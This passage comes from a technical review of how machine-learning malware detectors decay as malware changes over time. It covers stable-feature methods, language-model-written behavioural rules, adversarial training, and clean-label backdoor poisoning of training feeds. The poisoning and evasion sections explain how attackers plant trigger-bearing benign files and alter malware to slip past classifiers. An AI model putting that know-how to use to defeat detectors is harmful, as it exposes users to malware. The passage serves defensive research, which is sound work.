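An outside test found much less benefit. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, added APIGraph to a neural network with Drebin's features, trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from each year up to 2025. APIGraph raised AUT for 2015 from 0.859 to 0.868, whereas the original study, which also trained such a network on 2014 and tested it on 2015, reported a rise from 0.829 to 0.878. By 2018 the gain in the newer test was zero, and from 2020 to 2024 the network performed very slightly worse with APIGraph than without it.

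The studies may disagree partly because they selected malware differently. Zhang and colleagues required 15 antivirus detections, while Zheng and colleagues required five and so included more doubtful cases. The newer study also lists macro-F1 as its metric. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for malware and goodware, which tends to make differences look smaller. Neither point obviously explains why the gain vanishes after three years.

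### Limiting the weight of unstable features

Angioni and colleagues look for the features whose decline hurts a linear classifier most. At time t, the average score of malware is the sum of each feature's weight times the share of malware that has the feature, plus a constant. The weights are fixed after training, so the average score can change only if those shares change. Its change per month is approximately

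Σ δ_j, where δ_j = w_j × m_j

δ_j is the T-stability of feature j, w_j is the feature's weight, and m_j is the slope of a straight line fitted to the share of malware that has the feature each month. A large negative δ_j means that the feature is moving malware towards the benign side of the threshold.

Take `PACKAGE_ADDED`, an intent that lets an app react when the user installs another one. Drebin gave it a weight of +0.703, and its share among malware was falling by 3.19 percentage points a month:

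δ = 0.703 × (−0.0319) ≈ −0.0224

If the trend continued for a year, this one feature would lower the average malware score by about 0.27. A feature with a negative weight and a rising share, such as the Google address discussed earlier, also lowers the score.

To build their classifier, SVM-CB (for "custom bounds"), Angioni and colleagues first trained an ordinary linear model and calculated δ for all 465,608 features from the dated training apps. They then retrained the model, keeping the weights of the 100 features with the most negative δ between −r and r, and tried r = 0.8 and r = 0.2. With r = 0.2, `PACKAGE_ADDED` can lower the average score by at most 0.2 × 0.0319 ≈ 0.006 a month.

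The training apps were from 2014 and the test apps from 2015 and 2016. Drebin detected 76.4% of malware in the first month, 28.8% around the sixteenth and 45.3% near the end. The tightly bounded version of SVM-CB started below 70%, stayed at about 50–60% for most of the test and finished at 35.8%. The loosely bounded version went from 69.4% to 43.2%. SVM-CB therefore detected more malware in the middle of the period, while Drebin detected more at the start and end. In a comparison restricted to false positive rates below 5%, Drebin also led at first and fell behind around the tenth month, so SVM-CB's advantage did not come only from flagging more apps.

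It is less clear that the bounds caused the improvement. A bound of 0.8 does not affect `PACKAGE_ADDED`, whose weight was already 0.703. Of the 20 unstable features that Angioni and colleagues list, only two had weights above 0.8. Yet the loosely bounded version lost seven points of recall in the first month, a large loss for such a mild restriction. SVM-CB also uses a different training procedure from the ordinary model, which may account for some of the change. Running the new procedure without any bounds would show whether it does.

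On newer apps, the method helped only in later years. In Zheng and colleagues' test, it lowered Drebin's AUT from 0.858 to 0.824 for 2015 and kept it slightly lower through 2018. From 2019 onwards it raised AUT, from 0.645 to 0.716 for 2021 and from 0.595 to 0.636 for 2025. Few maintainers would leave a classifier unchanged for five years, so such a late advantage has limited practical value.

### Spreading the weight evenly

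Demontis and colleagues published Sec-SVM in 2017. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the classifier spreads its weights more evenly across features, so that a malware author can't evade it by changing a few. It doesn't try to predict which features will decline.

A made-up example shows the benefit and drawback of weighting features evenly. Suppose ten features are signs of malware, and a classifier flags any app that scores above 1.9. An ordinary model gives two of the features a weight of 1.5 each and the other eight 0.125 each. An even model gives all ten a weight of 0.4.

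| App | Ordinary weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with all ten features | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same malware without the two strong features | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Benign app with only the eight weak features | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Malware with only the two strong features | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The malware author has to remove two features to evade the ordinary model and six to evade the even one. But the even model misclassifies one benign app and one malicious app, both of which the ordinary model gets right, because it can't give its best evidence more than an even share of the weight. The loss of accuracy depends on how concentrated the useful evidence is. SVM-CB, which limits weights in a similar way for just 100 features, gives a rough idea of the loss. Its first-month recall was about seven points or more below Drebin's, though the same doubt about the training procedure applies.

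Even weights are also a better defence against a few abrupt changes than against slow drift across many features. If the share of malware containing each of the ten features fell by three percentage points a month, the average score would fall by 0.12 a month under either model, because the weights in each model add up to 4.0. Chen and colleagues included Sec-SVM in their comparison of old and updated feature lists, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of even weights on decay.

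### Learning what stays the same from month to month

SVM-CB works on one feature at a time and needs a linear model. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks, which combine features. They call a feature temporally invariant if it meets two conditions in every period:

|r(period) − r(training)| ≤ ε and |r(malware) − r(goodware)| ≥ δ

Here r is the share of apps that have the feature, and ε and δ are chosen limits (this δ is unrelated to T-stability). The left-hand condition requires the feature's overall frequency to stay close to its training value, and the right-hand one requires the classes to keep differing.

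The frequency condition is not very sensitive to changes in malware when malware is rare. Suppose 10% of apps are malicious and a feature stays in 10% of goodware. If the share of malware with the feature drops from 60% to 20%, the feature's overall frequency only falls from 15% to 11%. The other condition therefore has to provide most of the protection against such a feature.

Zheng and colleagues studied apps from 2014 to 2021 and found that the ten features that best separated the classes during training kept separating them afterwards, but the F1 of an ordinary neural network still declined. They attribute this to ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the whole training set. A feature that worked very well for six months and then stopped working can still perform well on average, so the network relies on it.

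Their training method, TIF, splits the training apps by month and proceeds in two stages. In the first stage, it trains the network to distinguish malware from goodware within each month. It represents each class by several reference points rather than one, so that different malware families don't all have to look alike. In the second stage, it adds a penalty for scores whose meaning changes between months:

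penalty = average over months e of (∂R_e / ∂s_e)², evaluated at s_e = 1

R_e is the classification loss in month e, and s_e multiplies all of that month's scores. When the derivative isn't zero, making the scores larger or smaller would reduce that month's loss. Suppose the network gives a group of apps a score of 2, equivalent to a malware probability of 88%. In a month when 88% of the group is malicious, the derivative is zero. In a month when only 60% is malicious, the derivative is 2 × (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.56, and its square adds 0.31 to the sum for that group. The network can reduce the penalty by relying on features that indicate the same probability every month.

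The test used 308,637 benign and 48,707 malicious apps from 2014 to June 2025, and the classifiers were trained only on apps from 2014. The table gives AUT without and with TIF for three kinds of static features: Drebin's, measures of how central sensitive calls are in an app's call graph, and lists of permissions.

| Test year | Drebin's features | Call graph | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 → 0.928 | 0.842 → 0.902 | 0.771 → 0.833 |
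| 2018 | 0.726 → 0.794 | 0.713 → 0.755 | 0.686 → 0.726 |
| 2021 | 0.689 → 0.717 | 0.676 → 0.713 | 0.609 → 0.653 |
| 2025 | 0.616 → 0.654 | 0.600 → 0.636 | 0.547 → 0.588 |

TIF helped in every case but didn't stop the decay. If these are macro-F1 scores, a classifier that labels every app benign would get about 0.47 when a tenth of the apps are malicious, so 0.65 in 2025 is a poor result. For 2021, the much simpler SVM-CB did as well with Drebin's features, scoring 0.716.

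Most of the gain also seems to come from training with several reference points rather than from the penalty. With Drebin's features, Zheng and colleagues raised the 2015 score from 0.859 to 0.913 through this training, then to 0.928 by adding the penalty. For 2021, adding the penalty lowered the score slightly, from 0.720 to 0.717. TIF helped less with new families than with familiar ones. In the last of ten successive test segments, the gain was 0.042 for families in the training data and 0.024 for families absent from it.

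TIF can also reduce the number of retrainings. Zheng and colleagues tested it on apps from 2015 to 2021, labelling 100 more apps and retraining whenever F1 fell below 0.90. TIF needed 38 updates and Chen, Ding and Wagner's hierarchical contrastive classifier needed 65, so TIF used 2,700 fewer labels. In practice, the maintainer would also have to label apps to know when F1 had fallen below 0.90.

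The features that TIF relied on most included intents triggered by user activity and by the installation of other apps, which is surprising given the SVM-CB results. `USER_PRESENT` and `PACKAGE_ADDED` fit that description, and both were among the most unstable features in Angioni and colleagues' list, which also came from 2014 apps. Both findings can be right. A feature that falls from 60% to 40% of malware while staying at 5% of goodware has a steep downward trend but is still good evidence of malware. T-stability penalises the trend regardless of how much evidence the feature still provides.

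### Adding behaviour to static features

The features so far all come from reading a file. Trident (May 2026), the system that worked without monthly labels, also uses the behaviour of Windows programs, such as starting other programs or changing system settings. The idea is that a malware author can alter a file's section sizes without affecting what it does, but to change its behaviour they must find another way to achieve the same end.

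Saul and colleagues collected sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 benign programs from BODMAS. They gave the reports of the first month's 4,307 malicious programs to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, and asked it to write rules that detect the malicious behaviour. It wrote 13,998 rules. They kept the 8,648 that passed their checks, which included matching none of that month's 7,006 benign programs, then grouped rules that described the same behaviour.

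The filtering was necessary because the language model produces too many false positives by itself. When it classified 1,000 reports directly, it caught 96.2% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of benign programs. In one case, it treated a change to internet proxy settings as malicious, but the corresponding rule matched 2.3% of benign programs.

Trident takes a majority vote among a static decision-tree model, the rules and the language model's own reading of the report. The rules vote "malicious" if more than six groups match, "benign" if none does, and "uncertain" otherwise. Saul and colleagues trained the system on the first month's data and never updated it. Over the next 12 months, it detected an average of 96.4% of malware and flagged 0.03% of goodware. The static model alone detected 93.6% and flagged 0.10%.

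The static model handled drift poorly. The next table compares the share of malware it missed with the share missed by the rules, which the language model backed up in doubtful cases.

| Month | Known families, static | Known families, rules | New families, static | New families, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 50.3% | 24.1% |
| April 2020 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
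| July 2020 | 11.1% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 3.4% | 27.0% | 16.8% |

Behavioural features don't guarantee this stability. Neurlux, an older neural network that also uses sandbox reports, lost accuracy in the later months, as did decision trees trained on the same reports. Saul and colleagues suspect that the language model was more stable because of its general knowledge. They cite another sandbox dataset in which the word "Spotify" occurred only in malware. An ordinary classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, whereas a language model has enough background information about the music service to avoid writing such a rule.

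That knowledge could also include BODMAS, which came out years before the language model. As a check, Saul and colleagues had a closely related model write new rules from malware first seen in 2026, and these detected 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The check doesn't test for drift, though, because they didn't train on earlier samples and test on later ones. They also couldn't measure false alarms because they had no new goodware.

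Each file takes five minutes in the sandbox, so a service that receives 10,000 files a day would need about 35 sandboxes running around the clock. VirusTotal, which receives a million new files a day, would need about 3,500. Saul and colleagues expect a real deployment to use other methods for the easy files. The test left out programs without a usable report, including 47% of BODMAS's goodware, so the false alarm rate may be different for those files.

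### What happens once authors respond

All these methods estimate a feature's stability from past data, which is weak evidence of what malware developers will do once a product relies on that feature. Developers can quickly find out whether a change works. Saul and colleagues cite research finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner detects them.

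The drift experiments suggest that past stability does carry over to some extent under ordinary pressure. TIF and SVM-CB used only information from 2014, and both still had an advantage over ordinary training in 2025, against malware from real writers, many of whom were presumably trying to evade antivirus products. But none of those writers was responding to TIF or SVM-CB, and Zheng and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to the detector.

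A stronger reply would be that some behaviours are hard for malware authors to replace. Malware that has to survive a restart needs some way of starting again, and Saul and colleagues argue that inventing a new one is much harder than adding dummy code to a file. They don't test this against a malware author who knows the rules, and the rules' errors suggest that hiding the behaviour is easier than changing it. The malware that the rules missed had much shorter reports than the malware they caught, often because it had crashed or had apparently detected the sandbox and stayed inactive.

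Keeping a static model in the vote helps only partly with such files. If a report is nearly empty, no rule matches and the rules vote "benign". Trident then flags the file only if the static model and the language model both vote "malicious", and the language model has little more information to use than the rules did.

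## Training on deliberately altered samples

None of the methods for choosing durable features was tested against a malware author who was responding to that particular classifier. A defender can simulate such an author through adversarial training, which means training on malware altered to fool the current model. Experiments have found large gains against attackers who alter their files in similar ways, but small gains or none against later malware, even though some of it comes from attempts to evade detection.

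### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on the training files. Adversarial training looks for the model with the smallest average error after each file has undergone the most damaging change that the defender allows for. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, write the objective as

min over φ of E [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_φ(x′), y) ]

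Here φ stands for the weights of the model f, y is the true label, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training files. Δ(x) is the set of permitted altered versions of file x. The attacker solves the inner maximum by picking the version that the model handles worst, and the defender then solves the outer minimum by adjusting the weights. In practice, the defender alternates between these two steps, because every change to the weights can change which alteration is worst.

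The earlier classifier has weights of +2 for sending messages, +1 for reading contacts and −1 for having a settings screen, and a constant of −1.5. A malicious app that sends messages and reads contacts scores +1.5. If Δ(x) allows adding features but not removing them, the worst change for the classifier is adding a settings screen. This lowers the score to +0.5 and raises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), from 0.20 to 0.47. Training on the altered app pushes the weight for settings screens towards zero. Once the weight reaches zero, adding a settings screen no longer lowers the app's score from +1.5.

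But a benign app that sends messages, has a settings screen and doesn't read contacts now scores +0.5 instead of −0.5, which is a false alarm. The classifier has lost a useful sign of goodware because malware could copy it.

The result depends heavily on which modified versions of a file x the defender includes in Δ(x). A set that is too small leaves out changes that attackers will make, while one that is too large lowers the model's accuracy by training it against files that nobody will write. The objective also has no term for time. Because Δ(x) contains only modifications of existing files, a malware family with new code may lie far outside it.

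### Altered features and altered programs

The easiest way to produce altered samples is to change the numbers in the feature vector without changing the program. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, and they call a change to the program itself a problem-space attack. Neither term is related to feature-space drift. "Feature-level" and "program-level" are clearer names.

Many feature vectors do not correspond to any program. For example, the shares of the 256 byte values in a Windows file must add up to 1, but an algorithm that adjusts each number separately can raise one share without lowering any other. Other vectors correspond only to programs that are useless to an attacker. Removing the `SEND_SMS` permission from malware that sends premium-rate messages gives a valid Drebin vector, but the app can no longer make money.

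A malware author who adds an imported function to make a program look more benign will also change the file's size and byte histogram. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced the term "side-effect features" for such by-products. Under the conditions it set for a realistic attack, the attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered program must behave as before, look plausible and survive any preprocessing. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues for generating altered malware at program level from the start, because feature changes are so hard to translate back into programs.

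It isn't settled how much this matters to a defender, who needs useful training data rather than working malware. *PAD* (2023) reports that side effects did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments with a refined version of Drebin's features. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which training on altered features also protected classifiers against altered files, provided the features were rich and well chosen.

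Early results were inconsistent even for feature-level attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) describes retraining neural networks on 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. Networks trained on equal amounts of malware and goodware became harder to fool only with 250 samples. Networks trained on other proportions became easier to fool again when too many altered samples were added, with up to 79% of altered malware evading detection.

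### Altered samples as predictions of future malware

Bošanský and colleagues, most of whom worked at the antivirus company Avast, tested whether altered samples resemble the malware that comes next. They had reason to think drift is partly predictable, because a family that is spreading fast one month will probably still be spreading the next, malware authors copy each other's techniques, and authors whose files get caught have a motive to make small, easy changes.

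Researchers had also got encouraging results in spam filtering by training classifiers to anticipate the sender's response. In one study that Bošanský and colleagues cite, such a classifier stayed above 95% accuracy for four years while an ordinary one fell from 97% to 75%. Bošanský and colleagues set a harder test by comparing each method with a model that they retrained every period. To see how much a perfect prediction would help, they also trained an "upper bound" model on some files from the test period itself, which nobody could do in practice.

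The experiments used two sets of Windows files, both with EMBER's 2,381 features. On the 2018 EMBER data, classifiers were trained on three months of files and tested on the next month, in nine rounds. The other set contained about 3.7 million files that Avast received between July and December 2019, and classifiers were trained on four weeks and tested on the fifth. Most of the work dates from 2022, so these are historical results.

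Two methods altered the samples by changing their feature values directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the same amount in whichever direction raises the model's loss. The other, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), moves each feature in proportion to its effect on the loss. Both then correct impossible values, such as negative counts in a histogram.

Adversarial training made the model better at detecting altered samples, though with PGD the improvement was noticeable only when the threshold allowed many false alarms. On real malware from the next period, adversarial training made almost no difference. FGSM raised detection by 1.2 percentage points in two of the EMBER months with a strict threshold, but lowered it by about 0.6 points on average with a looser one. PGD was slightly worse than ordinary training on both datasets, by up to three points.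 The upper bound on EMBER was 5 to 12 points above ordinary training, so a good prediction could have improved the results.

#### Imitating past changes

Bošanský and colleagues also tried to learn how malware had changed in the past and to repeat those changes. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator altered malware from earlier weeks or months to resemble later malware of the same family. Another network was trained to turn the result back into the original, which prevents the generator from producing one convincing sample repeatedly.

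They then applied the learned changes to the current training malware and added the altered samples to the training set. Some of these samples combined one family's malware with changes learned from another, to imitate malware authors who copy techniques.

GANs take a lot of computation to train, so this experiment used only 100 features and the 21 families whose features had changed most. The table shows the percentage-point change in detection rate compared with ordinary retraining, at a target false positive rate of 1%.

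| Added to the training data | EMBER, average | EMBER, best month | Avast, average | Avast, best week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-altered samples | −0.6 | minimal | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| GAN predictions | +1.3 | +3.7 | +3.2 | +13 |
| Real files from the test period | +5.9 | +15 | +7.0 | +24 |

On average, the GAN predictions achieved about a fifth of the possible gain on EMBER and nearly half on Avast's files. They helped in every EMBER month. In two of the Avast weeks, they did slightly worse than ordinary training, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the last Avast week, the false positive rate was three times the ordinary model's.

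The choice of families favours prediction. Bošanský and colleagues picked the 21 families by measuring how far each one's test data had moved from its training data, which a maintainer can't know in advance. This was reasonable because no forecast can help with a family that doesn't change. But the gain across all malware would probably be smaller, and they didn't test whether the method works with the full set of features.

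Frequent retraining mattered far more than adding either kind of synthetic sample. Avast models trained on files from July and early August detected only 60–75% of malware in some October weeks, while models trained on September files detected over 95%.

FGSM's poor performance makes sense because its changes exploit the weaknesses of one model, which a malware author trying to get past several antivirus products may never come across. The GAN instead learned from changes that malware authors had made, whatever their reasons.

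### Do older models become easier to attack?

A separate question is whether a model that has aged is also easier to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) tested this on KronoDroid apps from 2008 to 2020, without any adversarial training. The study used seven types of classifier and two kinds of features: 166 static ones (permissions and intents) and 288 counts of system calls recorded while the apps ran, either on real phones or on an emulator. It compared three ways of training:

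- **Same-year:** train and test on different apps from one year.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on later years without updating.
- **Expanding-window:** train on all apps up to a given year and test on later ones.

The main measure, RobustDrop, is the fall in accuracy on altered apps compared with the same-year test. Under FGSM, RobustDrop increased with the number of years between training and testing, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 across the four combinations of features and devices.

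RobustDrop doesn't separate the effect of the attack from ordinary decay, because a model that gets worse at classifying new apps will also get worse at classifying altered ones.

| Features and device | Training | Accuracy, unaltered apps | Accuracy, altered apps | Correct verdicts flipped | RobustDrop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | Cross-year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 |
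| Static, emulator | Expanding | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 |
| Static, phone | Cross-year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 |
| Static, phone | Expanding | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 |
| System calls, emulator | Cross-year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 |
| System calls, emulator | Expanding | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 |
| System calls, phone | Cross-year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 |
| System calls, phone | Expanding | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 |

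With system calls, the attack flipped almost no verdicts in the cross-year test, yet RobustDrop was 17 or 18 points, so nearly all of that drop must be ordinary decay. The tests with static features are better evidence of a real link between age and vulnerability, because the attack did a lot of damage there. In several of them, accuracy fell more steeply with time on altered apps than on unaltered ones, especially for models trained on the earliest years.

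Retraining on an expanding window helped only partly, and only with static features. Even with those features, the attack flipped a larger share of correct verdicts after retraining than before. On phones, RobustDrop fell by 8.2 points, but accuracy on altered apps rose by only 1.9 points. If the table's figures are plain averages, most of the decrease in RobustDrop came from a lower same-year baseline rather than a more robust model.

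The study computed every alteration against a substitute model, a simple logistic regression, and then tried the same altered vectors on the seven real targets. An attack can fail in this setting just because the target differs from the substitute, so a low success rate doesn't mean that a target would withstand an attacker who could query it. The study also altered only feature vectors, without checking whether a working app could have the resulting features.

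The SPSA attack had a success rate of zero because the validity check undid all its changes to static features. SPSA tries small random changes to estimate which ones would help the attack. It altered nine static features per app, but a permission is either present or absent, so the study kept the values valid by rounding each one to 0 or 1. If SPSA moved a permission from 0 to 0.3, for example, rounding returned it to 0, and the classifier received the original app. With FGSM, between four and five of the nine allowed changes remained after rounding. The study therefore does not treat SPSA's results as evidence of robustness. Other evaluations could avoid mistaking such a result for robustness by reporting how many changes remain after the validity check.

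### AdvDA under attack

Adversarial training is more complicated when the classifier is also adapting to drift. AdvDA, the domain adaptation method described earlier, trains on old and new files together, so the defender can alter only the new files or both sets. Because the model learns to represent files from both periods similarly, the resistance to attacks it learns from altered old files might carry over to new ones.

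In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026), Li and colleagues tested this on Windows malware from 2024. They kept the old files from March to May, adapted the model each month with 500 new labels, and tested it on the following month, from August to December. They considered two attackers:

- The feature-level attacker knows everything about the model and can change every pixel of the image that represents a file, by up to 2/255 of the full range in the weak version and 8/255 in the strong one. The attacker uses PGD, here in many small steps, and doesn't have to produce a working program.
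- The program-level attacker can only submit files and read the model's score. The attack, MalGuise, changes the control flow of a real program in ways meant to preserve its behaviour and adds no more than 5% to its size.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned AdvDA on samples altered by one attack, then tested it against both. The middle columns of the table give the share of detected malware that evaded the model after alteration, and the last column gives the share of unaltered malware that the model detected. All figures are averages over the five months and three false positive rates from 0.5% to 2%. The feature-level training in the table used the weak version.

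| Altered samples in training | Weak feature attack | Strong feature attack | Altered programs | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Features, new files only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| Features, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Programs, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Programs, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

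Training against one attack did not protect against the other. A model trained on altered programs was as vulnerable to feature-level changes as an unprotected model, and after training on altered features, altered programs still evaded detection about as often as before. This is evidence that feature-level training does not stop real altered files, at least for this kind of detector. Feature-level attacks make small changes to every pixel, which is very different from the large changes in a few places that come from altering a program.

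Even within one type of attack, protection depended on the attack's strength. The often-quoted fall in attack success from 100% to 3.2% applies to the weak version. Against the strong version, the lowest success rate was 12.1%. Achieving it required training on strong alterations, which reduced detection of unaltered malware to 57.5%.

Altering the old files was essential against feature-level attacks, cutting the weak attack's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. Against altered programs, it improved results by less than two percentage points, which is small given the month-to-month variation, and detection of unaltered malware fell by more than half. Suppose 1,000 malicious programs arrive, all altered by an attacker, and the success rates in the table apply to all the malware that each model would otherwise detect. The unprotected model would catch about 612, the model trained on new altered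 programs 664, and the model trained on both old and new altered programs 303. Preparing this last model also took 18.4 hours each month, compared with 0.8 hours when only the new programs were altered.

Li and colleagues explain the difference by noting that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so training on examples from old malware does little to help the model recognize new malware. But they also replaced the old malware with its altered versions instead of adding those versions to the originals, so the model no longer trained on ordinary old malware. That may be a simpler explanation for the loss of accuracy. Training on both would show whether the loss comes from the alterations or from the missing originals.

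The 12.9% success rate against the unprotected model offers little reassurance, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that every model had detected, which left the files that were easiest to recognise. They did this to compare the models fairly. In a check on these files, the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older neural network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network, which was pretrained on photographs, is insensitive to small local changes.

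### Pursuing both goals at once

If adversarial training protects against particular attacks and new labels protect against drift, a maintainer will want both. According to *DeepTrust* (2025), a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors had separate tracks for feature-level attacks, program-level attacks and drift.

McFadden and colleagues tested the combination on Hypercube's Android apps, using seven classifiers with Drebin's features. Their attack program learns by trial and error which pieces of code from benign apps to add to malware. For adversarial training, they gave the program full access to the model and repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining 15 times.

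Without any other updates, this lowered the average F1 in the first test month from 0.80 to 0.75 but raised the three-year AUT from 0.27 to 0.30. Altered programs therefore helped a little against later malware, unlike most of the altered features in Bošanský and colleagues' tests. The random forest's AUT rose from 0.24 to 0.32, but the hierarchical contrastive classifier's fell from 0.29 to 0.26.

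The next table compares this with active learning on 400 labels a month. The last column gives the success rate, averaged over time, of an attacker with full access to the original model.

| Training | AUT for F1 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.27 | 99.9% |
| Active learning | 0.50 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once, no updates | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then active learning | 0.48 | 19.4% |
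| Active learning with new altered samples every month | 0.49 | 0.6% |

Active learning raised AUT about eight times as much as adversarial training did, but it gave almost no protection against the attack. McFadden and colleagues call resisting drift and resisting attack "largely orthogonal" goals. The two can still interfere with each other, because ordinary monthly updates reduced some of the protection from the initial adversarial training. Adding altered versions of each month's newly labelled malware restored that protection and lowered AUT only slightly.

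The near-zero attack success rates apply to an attacker who never adapts. When McFadden and colleagues trained a new attack program against the protected models, it succeeded 9.9% of the time, and a different attack succeeded 16.3% of the time. Which code the attacker could add mattered much more. When the researchers repeated the adversarial training with only half of the available code fragments, an attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with all the fragments succeeded 91.3% of the time. A malware author isn't limited to the defender's collection, so the defender would have to keep extending it.

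One way to avoid this race is to build the protection into the model. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android detector whose malware score can't fall when someone adds features to an app. In the three-feature classifier, that would mean forbidding negative weights. Earlier detectors of this kind lost a lot of accuracy because no feature could count as a sign of goodware, and one lost about 13% of its detection rate. MalSets restricts less of the model. It first encodes each feature separately as a list of numbers, then keeps the highest value at each position across all the app's features. Adding a feature can't lower these values, so only the last step, which turns them into a score, needs the restriction. Herzog and colleagues report that none of five families of attacks evaded MalSets over 30 months of testing, and that it performed as well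 as the best detectors on unaltered apps.

The guarantee covers only additions, and the study leaves out attackers who remove or obfuscate features. Drift can also remove features. When a malware family moves to a new server, the old address disappears from its apps, and the score can fall as it would in any other detector. MalSets handles the new address separately, using a general text model that turns every string into numbers, including strings that never occurred in training. In Hypercube, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not occurred in training.

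## Poisoned updates and malware that avoids the drift detector

Every remedy that retrains on new files, including active learning, lets outsiders influence what the classifier learns. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) point out that security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files and often get them from services that accept files from anyone. An attacker can use the same services to place files in the next training set.

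### A planted file's path into the training data

Suppose an attacker submits a harmless calculator program with a small, unusual addition that they will later put in their malware. The calculator has to get through four steps before it can affect the classifier.

| Step | What has to happen for the attack to work | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The file reaches a feed that the maintainer uses | A limit on how many training files may come from one source |
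| Selection | The maintainer picks the file for labelling | A filter that holds back groups of files with the same odd feature values |
| Labelling | The file gets a benign label | An analyst who asks what the addition is for |
| Retraining | The model learns to treat the addition as a sign of goodware | Tests of the new model before users receive it |

Training only on selected files can make poisoning harder. A maintainer who trains on every incoming file will automatically include a poisoned file, but a maintainer who labels only the 50 most uncertain or most drifted files each month will include it only if it ranks among them. A file unusual enough to be selected is also easier for a filter or an analyst to notice.

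Labelling is much less of an obstacle than one might expect, because the calculator really is benign. Antivirus products have no reason to flag it, and an analyst who checks only whether it does harm will also label it benign.

### Poisoning with correct labels

In clean-label poisoning, every planted file has its true label. The attacks researchers have tested on malware classifiers are mostly backdoors, in which the model learns to associate a particular combination of feature values, called the trigger, with goodware. The model still works normally on files without the trigger.

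The three-feature classifier can illustrate this with a fourth feature for the trigger, whose weight starts at 0. Malware that sends messages and reads contacts scores +1.5. The attacker plants benign apps that contain the trigger, and the classifier trains on them with the same step size of 0.2. Each app lowers the trigger's weight by 0.2, so after eight apps the weight is −1.6. The same malware with the trigger added now scores 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, which counts as benign.

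The planted apps also lower the weights of their other features, but ordinary training apps share those features and can correct those weights. No ordinary app contains the trigger, so its weight stays uncorrected.

Severi and colleagues tested such attacks on the first EMBER dataset. They began with an attacker who knew the model and its training data and could set any feature. This attacker planted 6,000 benign files containing an eight-feature trigger, which made up 1% of the training set. The poisoned decision-tree model caught less than 3% of the malware that the clean model had detected, once that malware carried the trigger.

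A real attacker can't set features so freely. EMBER hashes most of its features, and many of the rest depend on each other, so Severi and colleagues found only 17 that their tool could reliably set in Windows programs. With 1% of the data planted and only those features available, the model still caught 56% to 83% of malware with the trigger, depending on how the attacker chose the values. A weaker attacker, who had a fifth of the training data and designed the attack on a different model, lowered detection by about 11 percentage points with 1% planted and 40 points with 4%. Goodware altered by the tool always kept its benign label, but only 61–66% of the successfully altered malware still did its original damage.

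Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, needed far fewer planted files. They reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone else's malware, so they designed a trigger to work mainly alongside features common to one family. They tested it on a neural network with Drebin's features, using 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. The planted apps made up 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Across ten families, 74% to 98% of the chosen family's malware evaded detection with the trigger. Between 9% and 66% of other malware carrying the same trigger also evaded detection, so the protection was often less selective than intended.

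They then limited the trigger to features they could add with real code, and included that code's side effects. The success rates for the three families tested were 79%, 92% and 93%.

A small labelling budget does not protect against an attack that poisons 0.1% of the training set. In a training set as large as Chen, Ding and Wagner's first, that is about 31 apps, which fits within a budget of 50 labels a month. The attacker would still have to get those apps selected for labelling.

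Both studies are now historical. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues split their apps at random to exclude drift in malware and goodware, so their results don't indicate how long a backdoor would last through later updates.

### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

Malware that gets past the classifier may still reach an analyst if a drift detector flags it. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested attacks on the classifier and detector at the same time. It paired a neural network with either CADE, which measures a file's distance from the centre of each class, or Transcendent, which checks how typical a file is of its predicted class.

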